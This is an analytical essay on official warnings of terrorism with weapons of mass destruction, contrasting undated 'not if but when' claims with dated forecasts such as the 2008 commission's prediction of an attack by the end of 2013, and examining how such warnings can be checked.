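# "Not if but when" and "by 2013": undated and dated warnings of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction

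## What a warning of attack must say before it can be checked

Since the 1990s, officials and terrorism experts, most of them American, have warned that terrorists will attack with a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). The term covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and, in some definitions, radiological ones. The warnings take two main forms. An inevitability claim is a statement, with no deadline, that an attack will certainly happen. A dated forecast is a statement that a described event will happen, or has some probability of happening, by a stated time.

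William Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, gave an undated warning in the *Washington Post* in July 1999. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000), he described a biological attack on the United States and insisted that the only open question was when it would come. In December 2008 a commission working at the request of Congress gave a dated warning. It judged that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. Kellerhals (2008) reported the forecast for a US government news service in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*.

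It is hard to think of anything that could show Cohen's claim to be wrong. Ten years without an attack would not refute it, since the attack may come in the eleventh. The commission set a date, but a critic who found on 1 January 2014 that no attack had happened would still have had to argue that the warning was wrong. "More likely than not" means a probability above one half, and a forecaster who gives 51% expects no attack almost half the time. A defender could also reply that the world had in fact acted, or point to some small incident and say that it counted.

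### Two attacks behind the warnings

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. *Assessing the Threat of Mass-Casualty Bioterrorism* (Ackerman and Pate, around 2003) puts the toll at 12 dead and over 1,000 injured. The attack alarmed officials because of the kind of group behind it, not the number of deaths, since a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people the following month. Cohen (2004), in *William S. Cohen Statement To 911 Commission*, said that Aum had shown that a small, committed group could make chemical weapons and use them on civilians, and that the cult had also seriously tried to acquire biological and nuclear weapons. His department's 1998 defense strategy held that political terrorists had often refrained from mass killing for fear of losing their supporters, whereas religious zealots "actively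 seek to maximize carnage". If that was right, only a lack of means held such groups back, and the means were spreading.

The Tokyo attack also gave some grounds for reassurance. Aum had a great deal of money and trained scientists, but, as critics cited by Ackerman and Pate pointed out, it still failed to kill on a mass scale. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, found that Aum's long effort to develop biological weapons had produced nothing usable. The attack was evidence that such groups would try to cause mass casualties, but also that succeeding was difficult. Officials who warned of worse attacks to come relied on the first point.

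In the autumn of 2001, within weeks of the September 11 attacks, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Danzig (2009) recounts in *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* that the FBI took about seven years to settle on a culprit, a lone American. Ackerman and Pate did not think that the sender had been trying to kill large numbers of people. But biological terrorism had been mostly theoretical until then, and they described "great concern" that the same person, or an imitator, would reach many more people next time. US forces in Afghanistan then learned that al-Qaeda had spent several years trying to obtain biological agents.

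Douglas Lovelace, who directed the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, wrote in his foreword to Leitenberg's study that these events magnified earlier fears "by orders of magnitude". He noted that within four years the federal government had committed almost $30 billion to counter the expected threat, with virtually no threat analysis.

### The five parts

To check a warning, a reader has to know what event the speaker means, where it would happen, by when, with what probability, and on what condition. Forecasters use the term resolution criteria for the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. Officials who warn of attacks seldom write these rules down, so the reader has to reconstruct them from the wording. In *Terror predictions*, the political scientist Mueller (2012) collected dozens of statements about coming attacks, made between 1974 and 2011. They illustrate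 most of the ways a warning can leave out information needed to check it, of which omitting the date is only the most obvious.

A warning must define the event it predicts, starting with the weapon. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, describes how the term "WMD" has broadened. At the turn of the century it meant nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Later users added radiological weapons, or "dirty bombs", which combine ordinary explosives with radioactive material, and some also added large conventional explosives. In 2004 Cohen counted nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. US criminal law also counts ordinary bombs, and under that definition a forecast of a WMD attack somewhere in the world is very likely to come true in any year.

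A single answer can use one term for very different events. In 2004 a television interviewer asked Michael Scheuer, who had led the CIA's bin Laden unit, whether he expected al-Qaeda to use a nuclear weapon in the United States. Scheuer spoke of "a nuclear weapon of some dimension", which he said might be an actual nuclear weapon, a dirty bomb or some other radiological device. Danzig argues that nuclear and biological attacks can be ten times as consequential as attacks with other weapons classed as weapons of mass destruction.

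A warning can name the weapon without saying how severe the attack will be. Bill Frist, then majority leader of the US Senate, spoke at Davos in January 2005 of "an inevitable bio-terror attack" that would come within ten years. He offered a deadline and complete certainty, which is more than most officials did, but in the words Leitenberg quotes, he did not say how large the attack would be. A repeat of the anthrax letters, which killed five people, would have made his sentence true, though he had just called the biological threat the greatest existential one in the world. Cohen's article has the same problem. The letters proved him right within about two years if he was predicting any biological attack on Americans, but not if he meant the scene he described, with thousands infected and hospitals turned into "warehouses for the dead and dying".

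A warning must also specify whether an attempt counts. A group may want to attack, may try to, and may succeed, and a speaker can move between these without anyone noticing. At a Senate hearing in February 2010, Dianne Feinstein asked Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, how likely an attempted attack in the United States was in the next three to six months. Blair's answer, "The priority is certain, I would say," was about what al-Qaeda wanted. The *New York Times* headlined its story, which Mueller includes, "Senators Warned of Terror Attack on U.S. by July".

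Place is usually the simplest part. The commission's warning of an attack "somewhere in the world" is the easiest to fulfill, and Cohen's warning of one in the United States is much harder. If a speaker gives no place, the fair reading is the whole world, and nobody should change that reading afterwards.

A warning that something will happen within a number of years must also say when those years begin. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, recalled on television in October 2000 that President Clinton had spoken of a "100 percent chance" of a chemical or biological attack on the country within the next ten years. Clarke did not say when Clinton had said it, and Mueller could date the remark only to the "1990s". Since Clinton took office in 1993, the ten years ended between 2003 and 2010. A biological attack may also be mistaken for a natural outbreak, so a forecast scored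 the day after its deadline may need to be rescored later. In one case that Danzig describes, a cult in Oregon sickened 600 people with salmonella, and the authorities blamed natural causes until a defector told them otherwise more than a year later.

Danzig declined to give a date. He wrote that terrorists' adoption of biological weapons "seems more likely than not", but that nobody could soundly calculate whether it would happen within a decade, a year or a month. He added that uncertainty about timing is not evidence that an event is improbable. This position is reasonable, since someone who does not know the date should not invent one. But "more likely than not" with no end date commits the speaker to very little, because even a small chance each year, if it never shrinks, adds up to a large one over enough years.

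The main problem with probability is vocabulary. In 2004 William Perry, another former defense secretary, gave "an even chance" of a nuclear terrorist strike within the decade, which means 50%. "More likely than not" means more than 50%. But "high probability" could mean 60% to one listener and 95% to another. The wording also changes as people repeat it. Bob Graham, the former senator who chaired the 2008 commission, called an attack simply "likely" in the statement that appears in Government Technology's *Report to Congress Nuclear and Biological*. Most people would take that to mean a higher probability than 51%.

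The last part is the condition. A conditional forecast applies only if its condition holds, so people must be able to tell whether it held, and "decisively and with great urgency" doesn't specify how much action would have been enough. Conditions are also easily left out when a forecast is repeated. On the day of the report's release, Kelemen's (2008) National Public Radio story included Graham stating the forecast without the "unless." The Arms Control Association likewise quoted the sentence without its opening clause.

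Dropping "unless we act" from a warning changes its meaning as well as the odds. An attack that action can prevent is not inevitable, so a person who says "unless we act" disagrees with one who says "only a matter of time," though the two may sound equally grim. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, the witness presenting the commission's report asked whether successful WMD attacks were inevitable, "or is there an alternative?"

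### Four hard cases

Some warnings fit neither of the two main forms neatly. Mueller's collection contains four that are worth taking apart.

| Speaker | Event | Place | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick Cheney, 2009 | Attempt at a catastrophic nuclear or biological attack | United States | None ("in coming years") | "High probability" | None for the attempt; success depends on US policy |
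| Eliza Manningham-Buller, as reported in 2008 | Al-Qaeda detonates a dirty bomb | A Western capital | None ("in the near future") | "In all likelihood" | None |
| John Negroponte, 2003 | Al-Qaeda attempts an attack with a nuclear or other WMD | Not stated | April 2005 | "High probability" | None |
| Graham Allison, 1995 | "Acts of nuclear terrorism" | American targets, at home or abroad | End of the decade | Not stated | No "determined program of action" |

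Cheney spoke two weeks after leaving office as vice president. The only hint of a date in his warning is the phrase "in coming years," which is the reporter's and may not reflect anything Cheney said. Without it, the warning gives a high probability and no date, which is weaker than a claim that an attack is inevitable. He added that whether the terrorists could "pull it off" depended on whether the new Obama administration kept the policies of the old one. If an attack succeeded, Cheney's supporters could blame the changes in policy, and if none did, they could credit the policies Obama had kept. An opponent would therefore have trouble naming an outcome that counted against him.

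The warning attributed to Manningham-Buller, a former head of the British security service MI5, is good in most respects. It predicts an actual attack, with a definite weapon in a definite kind of place, but its deadline is too vague. A reader in 2026 can fairly say that the near future of 2008 is over, but not on which day it ended. *The Observer* also reported that she "often said" this, and each repetition would reset the deadline. She may not have put it that way, though, and it would be unfair to fault her for a newspaper's summary. In a speech of November 2006, which Mueller also quotes, she was less specific, suggesting that "tomorrow's threat" would include chemical, bacteriological, radioactive and even nuclear means.

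Warnings that use phrases such as "in the near future" are best treated as undated, because anyone scoring them would have to choose a deadline, and that choice would largely determine the score.

Negroponte, then US ambassador to the United Nations, gave an exact deadline but a vague event. He wrote to a Security Council committee on 17 April 2003 and forecast that al-Qaeda would "attempt" an attack within two years. It is unclear whether an attempt includes trying to buy material, or a plot that police break up before it gets past talk. On a loose reading, Negroponte was almost certain to be right, given what al-Qaeda was already known to want. On a strict one, the public has little hope of establishing that he was wrong, because attempts can stay hidden. Danzig notes that Aum experimented with biological agents for three years without the authorities in Japan or anywhere else becoming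 aware of it. Only a reader of intelligence files could score Negroponte's forecast with any confidence, and the absence of a successful attack by April 2005 would not settle whether he was right.

Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published his warning in the *Washington Post* on 30 April 1995, shortly after the attacks in Tokyo and Oklahoma City. Without a determined program of action, he wrote, "we have every reason to anticipate" nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade was out. The deadline is clear, apart from whether the decade ended in 1999 or 2000, but he gave no probability. A decade without such an attack counts heavily against the judgment behind the warning if "every reason to anticipate" meant near certainty, but hardly at all if it meant that the danger was real enough to prepare for. The condition about a determined program makes the warning even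 harder to check, since his defenders can point to whatever the government did about nuclear security in those years, and his critics can reply that none of it was very determined.

Nine years later, Allison supplied the missing part in his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*. He judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the decade ahead to be "more likely than not", but only "on the current path".

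## Undated claims that an attack is certain to come

Several of the undated warnings became firmer as others repeated them. The phrase "not if but when" is associated with Cohen's article of July 1999, but in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's account it appears outside the quotation marks. It is a summary of Cohen's position by the critic Andrew Bacevich, who directed a center for international relations at Boston University. The passages that Bacevich quotes directly are about consequences, such as a pathogen that travels "across hemispheres in hours". Ten months later Cohen gave a time frame, in much milder language. According to AFP's *US faces 'quite real' threat of terrorist attack* (2000), he told NBC that the likelihood of an attack on American soil with nuclear, chemical or biological arms within ten years was "quite real", and added: "There is a chance it is going to happen."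 Few readers of the 1999 article would have guessed that he meant "a chance", but the two statements are compatible, since a person can think an attack certain in the long run and only possible within a decade.

Michael Osterholm, a former state epidemiologist of Minnesota, called a terrorist germ attack "not a question of whether but when", as Salon's *The battle over bio-terror* reported in 2000. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote in 1996 that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, "but some almost certainly will".

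In his 2004 interview, Scheuer was more careful about whether al-Qaeda would use a WMD in the United States than the short version of his remark suggests. "I don't believe in inevitability," he said, according to the transcript in Mueller's collection. "But I think it's pretty close to being inevitable." A month later four foreign-policy figures, among them the former senators Warren Rudman and Gary Hart, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that there was "little doubt" that al-Qaeda "intends to and can" detonate such a weapon on American soil. This claim about intention and ability is not quite a prediction, though most readers would take it as one.

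### Four days in May 2002

In the spring after the September 11 attacks, four senior members of the Bush administration said within four days of each other that further terrorism was certain or nearly certain, but only one was talking about weapons of mass destruction.

On Sunday 19 May, Vice President Cheney told Fox News that a future attack was "almost a certainty" and could come tomorrow, next week or next year, according to PBS NewsHour's *U.S. Warns Future Terrorist Attacks "Inevitable"* (2002). He told NBC, "Not a matter of if, but when" (Los Angeles Times, *Cheney Says Bush Handled Hijack Warning Correctly*). On the Wednesday he told CNN that it was "just a matter of time" and, more loosely, that "sooner or later somebody's likely to get through" (Kozaryn, *'Be Vigilant, Heed Alerts,' Cheney Warns*, 2002). He did not specify a weapon in any of these remarks.

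Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI (not the political scientist who collected the predictions), told a meeting of prosecutors on the Monday, "There will be another terrorist attack. We will not be able to stop it." He used the word "inevitable" when answering a question about suicide bombers like those then attacking Israelis. The meeting was closed to the press, so the wording comes from an Associated Press report. The FBI would not comment, but a Justice Department official confirmed the remarks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Expects Suicide Bomb Attack in U.S* (2002).

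At a Senate subcommittee hearing on the Tuesday, Senator Daniel Inouye asked Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, about the nature and size of the terrorist threat. Rumsfeld replied that terrorist networks had ties to states with weapons of mass destruction, that "they inevitably are going to get their hands on them", and that they "would not hesitate one minute in using them". The Acronym Institute's *We didn't need this treaty* (2002) reproduces the Pentagon transcript. Rumsfeld called it inevitable that terrorists would acquire the weapons. An attack followed only if one also accepted that they would not hesitate to use them, and the press accepted this at once. Cornwell (2002), in *Attacks on US will involve weapons of mass destruction, warns Rumsfeld*, wrote in *The Independent* that major attacks were "all but certain" and would "sooner or later" involve such weapons.

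Two days after Rumsfeld's testimony, CNN (2002) asked him whether he had been acting on a hunch or on new intelligence. He restated the claim without a date, saying that the terrorists would get the weapons "at some point in the future" and that this was all he had said.

Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security at the White House, told business executives that same Tuesday that another attack was "not a question of if, but a question of when", the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported.

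WBUR's *Investigating the Missed 9/11 Clues* (2002) pointed out that the warnings came less than a week after lawmakers had begun asking what the administration knew before September 11. CNN's interviewer told Rumsfeld that some critics thought officials were trying to change the subject. "Baloney," said Rumsfeld, who said he had been giving the same answer for months. The transcript supports him at least in showing that a senator raised the matter. Graham, a Democrat who then chaired the Senate intelligence committee, also called another attack "almost certain" in the same days, which counts against the critics. And law enforcement officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that intercepted communications about attacks had risen sharply over the previous three weeks. The warnings may still have been convenient for the White House, but officials also had other reasons to give them.

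Rumsfeld had used a similar phrase earlier in the same hearing, when he objected to a Senate committee's decision to cut more than $800 million from missile defense. He said he objected because it was "only a matter of time" before "terrorist states" could deliver weapons of mass destruction to American cities.

### Why no number of quiet years can refute the claim

"An attack will happen some day" means that there is a future date on which an attack happens. The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called statements of this form strictly existential and wrote that experience can verify them but never falsify them. One of his examples was "There are white ravens". Finding only black ravens cannot disprove it, because there may be a white one somewhere nobody has looked. Likewise, years without an attack cannot disprove an undated warning, because an attack may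 still happen later. A deadline makes the warning refutable, because the warning is false if no attack happens by then.

An undated claim that an attack will happen can never be proved wrong, and an attack at any time would prove it right. Calling the attack "inevitable" also implies that nobody could have prevented it, and the attack itself would be no evidence of that. The anthrax letters of 2001 showed that anyone who said in 1999 that Americans would suffer a biological attack was right, but they did not show that the attack was unpreventable.

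The claim also does not specify how large the danger is. Suppose the yearly risk, meaning the probability of an attack in a given year if none has happened before, stays constant at *p*. The chance of no attack in *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly risk | Years until an attack is more likely than not | Chance of an attack within 10 years | Chance within 50 years |
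|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 69 | 10% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 1% | 5% |

In every row the chance of escaping an attack shrinks towards zero as the years go by, so "not if but when" is equally true of all three. Yet a government facing the top row should treat the matter as an emergency, while in the bottom row the chance of an attack takes about 700 years to reach 50%. Someone who says only that an attack is certain has not said which row he believes. Years without an attack do make the top row harder to believe (25 consecutive ones would have a probability of only 7%), but he can accept a lower row and still claim that an attack is certain.

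The result depends on the risk staying constant, which it need not do. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 5% each year, to 0.95% in the second year, about 0.90% in the third, and so on, the risks for all future years add up to only 20%. Multiplying the chances of escaping an attack in each year gives about 82%, so the chance that an attack ever happens is about 18%. Most of that danger falls in the early years, and after 50 years the yearly risk is below 0.08%. Even if the risk starts at 10% and shrinks at the same rate, an attack is not certain, with a chance of about 87%.

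In general, an attack is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up without limit. They do if the risk never falls below some fixed level, however low, and they add up much faster if the risk grows. A yearly risk of 0.1% makes an attack more likely than not after about 693 years if it stays constant, but after about 74 years if it rises by 5% each year. The disagreement is therefore less about whether the danger exists than about whether it is rising or falling, and simply stating that an attack must come does not help settle that question.

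### "Inevitable" and "preventable"

In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison claimed that nuclear terrorism was inevitable on the current path, but also preventable. In an article of the same title, Allison (2018) recalled that skeptics most often objected to this pairing, arguing that something preventable cannot be inevitable. He admitted that his own replies mostly repeated the book and that the investor Warren Buffett came up with a better one.

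Buffett, whose companies included several that insured other insurers against very large losses, had concluded that a nuclear terrorist attack was virtually inevitable. His argument uses the same arithmetic as the table. If the chance of a successful attack is 10% every year for 50 years, the chance of at least one is 99.5%. If governments cut the yearly risk to 1%, the chance of no attack in 50 years rises from 0.5% to 60.5%. On this reading, an attack can be both "inevitable" and "preventable", because it is inevitable only if nothing is done to lower the risk.

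This resolves the contradiction but makes the claim more modest. "Inevitable on the current path" is a conditional forecast, and the 50 years are a deadline, though a distant one. Without the deadline the contradiction returns, because a steady risk of 1% a year still adds up to an 87% chance of an attack over 200 years. By that standard, lowering the risk to 1% a year only postpones an attack. To prevent one altogether, governments would have to keep reducing the risk, and Allison argued that his program could bring it to nearly zero.

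The calculation also doesn't show whether 10% is the right figure, since Buffett's argument assumes it. Buffett did act on his belief, which few people who issue such warnings have to do, by forbidding his companies to write insurance against nuclear terrorism. But this ban is weaker evidence for a high probability than it looks, because a reinsurer might sensibly refuse a risk of 0.1% a year if a single loss could ruin it.

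Even people who accepted Buffett's reasoning found it too "academic" for Washington, where officials wanted to know how likely an attack was now. Before his book went to press, Allison added his estimate for the coming decade at the urging of several referees.

### Means, motive and time

The officials who called an attack certain seldom set out their reasons in full, but their argument seems to be that the means of making these weapons are spreading, somebody wants to use them, and given enough time somebody will. Anderson (1998) set out much of this argument in *Microbes and Mass Casualties*, a Heritage Foundation paper. He quoted a CIA official, Gordon Oehler, who had testified that extremist groups were "increasingly learning how to manufacture chemical and biological agents". Anderson also thought, as Cohen's department did, that some terrorists no longer held back from mass killing.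 Cohen made the point about means in a PBS interview, *William S. Cohen*, saying that the number of countries developing such weapons was "bound to increase" as information spread over the internet.

The record of government weapons programs does not support Cohen's claim that the means of attack are spreading. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, reported that the US government put the number of states with offensive biological programs at four in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen by July 2001. Officials, academics and journalists almost all described a rising trend. Then the government took Libya, Iraq and Cuba off the list, and its statements about several of the remaining countries became so guarded that Leitenberg doubted the earlier figures as well. By 2008 the official number was apparently six. He concluded that the trend had probably been roughly flat.

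Rumsfeld's version of the argument depended on states passing weapons to terrorists. Leitenberg found no evidence that any state had given terrorists biological weapons, and he noted that US intelligence agencies had always thought it extremely unlikely. Iraq, the first country Rumsfeld named to the senators, was one of the three that later came off the list.

Leitenberg complained that government scientists had recently published a method for producing and dispersing powdered anthrax that had almost certainly not been public before. He used this against people who claimed that terrorists could already find working recipes online. But if the information was new in about 2008, knowledge was spreading at that time, which gives some support to the warning.

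The claim that somebody wants to use such weapons has held up best, and some skeptics were wrong about it. *Salon* reported in 2000, citing unnamed security experts, that bin Laden had apparently taken no steps to obtain germ warfare agents, but al-Qaeda had begun trying to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan in about 1997. Still, serious interest was rarer than the warnings implied. Leitenberg found no public sign that al-Qaeda had resumed this work after allied troops seized its facilities in December 2001, or that any other international terrorist group had started.

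The remaining argument for certainty is that somebody is bound to succeed given enough time, just as a six must turn up if a player keeps rolling a die. This holds only if each attempt has some real chance of success and the failures are unrelated. Aum's biological program had a ten-member team, five years and $20 million, according to a study by Leitenberg that *Salon* summarized. The cult tried at least seven times to cause mass death with germs, and nobody fell ill. It never obtained a disease-causing strain of either of its two bacteria, and al-Qaeda, a very different organization, failed at the same step. If groups of this kind fail for a common reason, ten more of them may add very little to the danger.

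Allison suggested that the common reason might be poor organization, which "appears to have been terrorists' Achilles' heel". Analysts of terrorism usually ask about motive, means and opportunity, and he added organizational capability, the skill to combine them. He thought the first three had all grown since 2001 in ways that should have produced many more large attacks. He warned that terrorists' poor organization could change overnight.

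The anthrax letters provide about the best argument for inevitability, because their sender did not need an organization. Leitenberg called the case an outlier because the man was a trained scientist with access to dangerous strains and excellent working conditions. But laboratories will keep employing such people, so the yearly risk probably stays above some fixed level greater than zero, which would make another attack of that kind certain in the long run. This argument supports a prediction of another small attack by an insider much better than it supports Cohen's scene of thousands infected.

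How informative the claim is depends on the severity of the attack it predicts. A few months before the letters, Sokolski (2001), in *Rethinking Bio-Chemical Dangers*, counted 71 known terrorist acts worldwide since 1900 that involved chemical or biological agents. They had killed 123 people, one of them American. At roughly seven acts per decade, another act somewhere in the world was close to certain within ten years, so predicting one was hardly a warning. The same records included no attack that killed thousands, so the rate of such attacks could not be estimated from them.

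### Vulnerability presented as threat

With so few attacks to go on, officials turned to studies of what an attack would do. Critics objected that these studies, called vulnerability assessments, assumed an attack and estimated only how badly the target would suffer. During the Cold War, American planners had instead made threat assessments, in which they examined an enemy's weapons, worked out how the enemy might use them, and prepared a defense. John Parachini, of the Monterey Institute's Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told *Salon* that vulnerability assessments were driving American policy on biological terrorism. Anyone can conjure up a worst case, he said, "but we can also conjure up a meteor hitting the Earth".

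In May 2000, a $2 million exercise in Denver simulated an attack in which terrorists had pumped plague bacteria into the air ducts of a theater. By the end of the scenario's first week, 400 people were dead. The exercise was a useful test of whether the city's hospitals could cope, but it could not show whether any group was able to carry out the attack, because the script began after the attack had succeeded.

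Cohen's best-known demonstration was also about how lethal anthrax is, which has no bearing on how probable an attack is. In 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Government experts later found that he had overstated the effect a hundredfold, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). The newspaper also cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans thought a germ or chemical attack on the country probable. Viewers could easily have taken the demonstration as evidence for that view.

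Leitenberg complained that officials encouraged the confusion. In July 2008 Jeffrey Runge, an assistant secretary of homeland security, promised Congress an illustration of "the current biological threat environment" and presented a model of what an attack might do to Providence, Rhode Island. Leitenberg called it "a classic vulnerability assessment, without any reference to a specific validated threat". He thought the department's 2006 risk assessment had a similar flaw. It ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the likelihood that someone would use each one by the damage that would follow. The damage estimates came from models, but the likelihoods rested on expert judgment and on intelligence that he suspected hardly existed. Running more scenarios would not make the ranking reliable if those likelihoods were guesses.

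Rumsfeld had already defended this approach to senators. He told them the Pentagon had moved from a "threat-based" strategy to a "capabilities-based" one because attackers who cannot match American forces will look for weak points instead. September 11 had shown how little warning intelligence might give. Studying weak points makes sense when an enemy can choose among them and hide his preparations, as Aum did. A government can use such a study to decide what to protect first, but the study doesn't estimate the yearly risk. Without that estimate, nobody can say whether an attack is probable, let alone certain.

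### The phrase as a call to prepare

The best defense of "not if but when" is that the people who said it meant to urge preparation, not to make a forecast. Ridge's sentence began "While we prepare for another terrorist attack". Russo's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened* describes "be prepared" as the main message of a February 1999 conference on bioterrorism. Osterholm was certain that a germ attack would come, and he used this to argue for better public health departments, which had received $88 million of a $10 billion counterterrorism budget. People buy fire extinguishers without knowing when a fire will start, and an official would be doing his job badly if he waited for a date before telling hospitals to get ready.

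Allison offered a more careful version. He wrote that threat equals likelihood times consequences. Since the consequences of nuclear terrorism would be devastating and the cost of reducing the risk was modest, he argued, it did not much matter whether the odds were 51% or 15%. He added that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy". His argument is convincing for inexpensive measures. Colorado's chief medical officer, Richard Hoffman, spent his share of the money on computers and pagers for local health officers, better tests for germs and a new epidemiologist, all useful in any epidemic.

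But if the phrase is not a forecast, as this defense holds, an attack does not prove the speaker right, and the phrase is not evidence that an attack is probable. It also doesn't help a government decide how much to prepare, because a yearly risk of 10% justifies a hundred times as much spending as a risk of 0.1% with the same consequences. Large-scale preparation is expensive, and by early 2009 the government had authorized $57 billion for biological defense. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Fighting Bio-Terrorism*, Bacevich was objecting to a plan to vaccinate more than two million members of the armed forces against anthrax, which he thought as misguided as the bomb-shelter mania of the 1950s and early 1960s. Leitenberg feared that the repeated warnings were themselves dangerous because they showed terrorists how useful biological weapons would be to them.

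Hoffman also said that an influenza pandemic was going to occur "sooner or later". In his 2005 study, Leitenberg repeated without objection a warning from World Health Organization officials that such a pandemic was "almost inevitable". The twentieth century had three of them, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, which gives a yearly risk of roughly 3%, and a health department can use that figure to decide how much vaccine to store. The people who called a catastrophic biological attack inevitable had no comparable record for estimating its risk.

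## The 2008 commission's forecast of an attack by the end of 2013

The best-known dated forecast came from a body that Congress had created to prevent an attack rather than to estimate when one would come. The 9/11 Commission had warned that the greatest danger of another catastrophe would come if the worst terrorists got hold of the worst weapons. Graham and Talent (2008), in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*, recalled that in 2007 Congress wrote some of that commission's main recommendations into law. The same act set up the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism. Its chairman was Bob Graham, the Democrat who had called another attack "almost certain" in 2002, and its vice-chairman was Jim Talent, a Republican former senator from Missouri. The leaders of the House and Senate chose all nine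 members.

The commissioners first met in May 2008 and reported in early December. In those six months they and a staff of about 20 interviewed more than 250 scientists, soldiers, intelligence officers and academics. They held eight major meetings, including a public hearing in New York, and visited a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, Britain and Russia. They were in Kuwait, waiting for a flight to Islamabad, when a bomb wrecked the hotel where they were to stay that night and killed more than 50 people. Graham said that this "made this effort a highly personal one". His account is in the record of a Senate hearing on 11 December 2008, published by the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs as *World at Risk* (2010). The record is also the best source on how the commission arrived at its date.

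### What the sentence commits the commission to

According to the forecast that opens the report's executive summary, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world by the end of 2013". The forecast applied unless the countries of the world acted "decisively and with great urgency" to prevent such an attack.

This forecast is unusually complete for a warning of this kind. Terrorists must actually use a weapon of mass destruction for it to come true, so a foiled plot, a failed purchase or an attack by a government's army doesn't count. An attack in Karachi or Moscow would fulfill it as well as one in New York. The deadline was 61 months away, and if the yearly risk was constant, a probability above one half over that period means a yearly risk above roughly 13%.

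The forecast is least precise about the weapon. The commission's mandate covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but according to a passage quoted in The Register's *US WMD report*, the commissioners decided early on to deal only with biological and nuclear ones because these had "the greatest potential to kill in the most massive numbers". The forecast is therefore most naturally read as predicting a biological or nuclear attack, and the commissioners added that a biological one was more likely. They set no minimum number of deaths.

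In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* (2009), Graham said the attack was more likely than not to come "before 2013", which would end the forecast period a year earlier. A few lines later he counted the months to the end of 2013, so the earlier deadline was probably a slip. The difference would matter to anyone checking the forecast, because the incidents with the best claim to fulfill it all happened in 2013.

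### What the number rested on

Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, asked the witnesses how they had arrived at 2013. Graham replied, "Obviously, that is a judgment." He said the commission had reached it partly by asking a wide range of people it thought capable of judging, and he named three developments that were "driving that schedule". China, India and Pakistan were enlarging their nuclear arsenals. Interest in nuclear power was reviving, which would spread the technology to states that might not guard it well. He thought the most important development was the rapid growth in the number of laboratories and scientists able to turn a harmless microbe into a lethal one, and he mentioned that a laboratory had re-created the 1918 influenza strain.

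Talent compared the reasoning to a sum, "Two and two and two and two make eight." He said that terrorists wanted these weapons and had tried to get them, and that if they got them, it was very unlikely that anyone could deter them from using them. Their existing organizations were capable of acquiring the weapons, and the opportunities to get the material were growing. Taken together, he said, these points were the conclusion of the people the commission had talked to, and "it is our gut instinct that this is a near-term risk". He also told the senators that the commission had no intelligence specifying 2013.

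Talent's four premises, if true, support the view that the danger is real and rising. But none of them specifies a yearly risk, so they don't justify a forecast of an attack within five years. A yearly risk of 3% would fit them as well as one of 13%, and at 3% the chance of an attack by the deadline would have been only about 14%.

The premise about organization is also the weakest. Leitenberg quotes the commissioners as accepting intelligence estimates of the "current rudimentary nature of terrorist capabilities" in biological weapons. Graham conceded in April 2009 that, in the view of officials and outside experts, no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty attack, but he argued that a group with enough cash could quickly buy all the expertise and materials it needed. Aum Shinrikyo had the cash, and its biological program still failed. The commission's better argument was that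 a trained scientist might turn terrorist, as the FBI believed had happened in the anthrax case. Tim Roemer, another commissioner, told the senators that al-Qaeda might be "a resume or two away" from a biological capability. That is a serious possibility, but such recruitment could happen soon or never, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate its probability over five years.

Talent gave another reason for the date. The attackers he feared most would be able to strike an American city with a biological weapon and then strike again three weeks later, and he said that this was "one of the reasons we have a 5-year limit in it". The commission wanted to show that the matter was urgent as well as important. Talent also said the commissioners believed the date, so it was a forecast as well as a way to hurry Congress along.

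In *Predicting Alarmism*, written the week after the release, a critic at the libertarian Cato Institute had already complained that in more than 100 pages the commissioners "simply make no attempt to explain how they got there", beyond saying that they had talked to many experts. He also pointed out that Graham Allison was one of the commissioners. Allison had applied the same words, "more likely than not", to nuclear terrorism in his 2004 book, though nothing in the hearing shows that he supplied the phrase.

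Graham's main outside support came from Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, who had spoken at Harvard on 2 December. Graham said McConnell "made almost exactly the same assessment" from his agency's point of view. In the opening part of the speech, McConnell described a survey of trends over the next 20 years and called biological weapons his greatest personal worry (McConnell, 2008, *Remarks and Q&A by the Director of National Intelligence Mr. Mike McConnell*). Hogan, a student reporter, wrote in *U.S. Intelligence Chief Tells Of Future Terror Threats* that McConnell also said that his agencies assess the likelihood of each type of weapon and that a nuclear attack is less likely, though "not eliminated".

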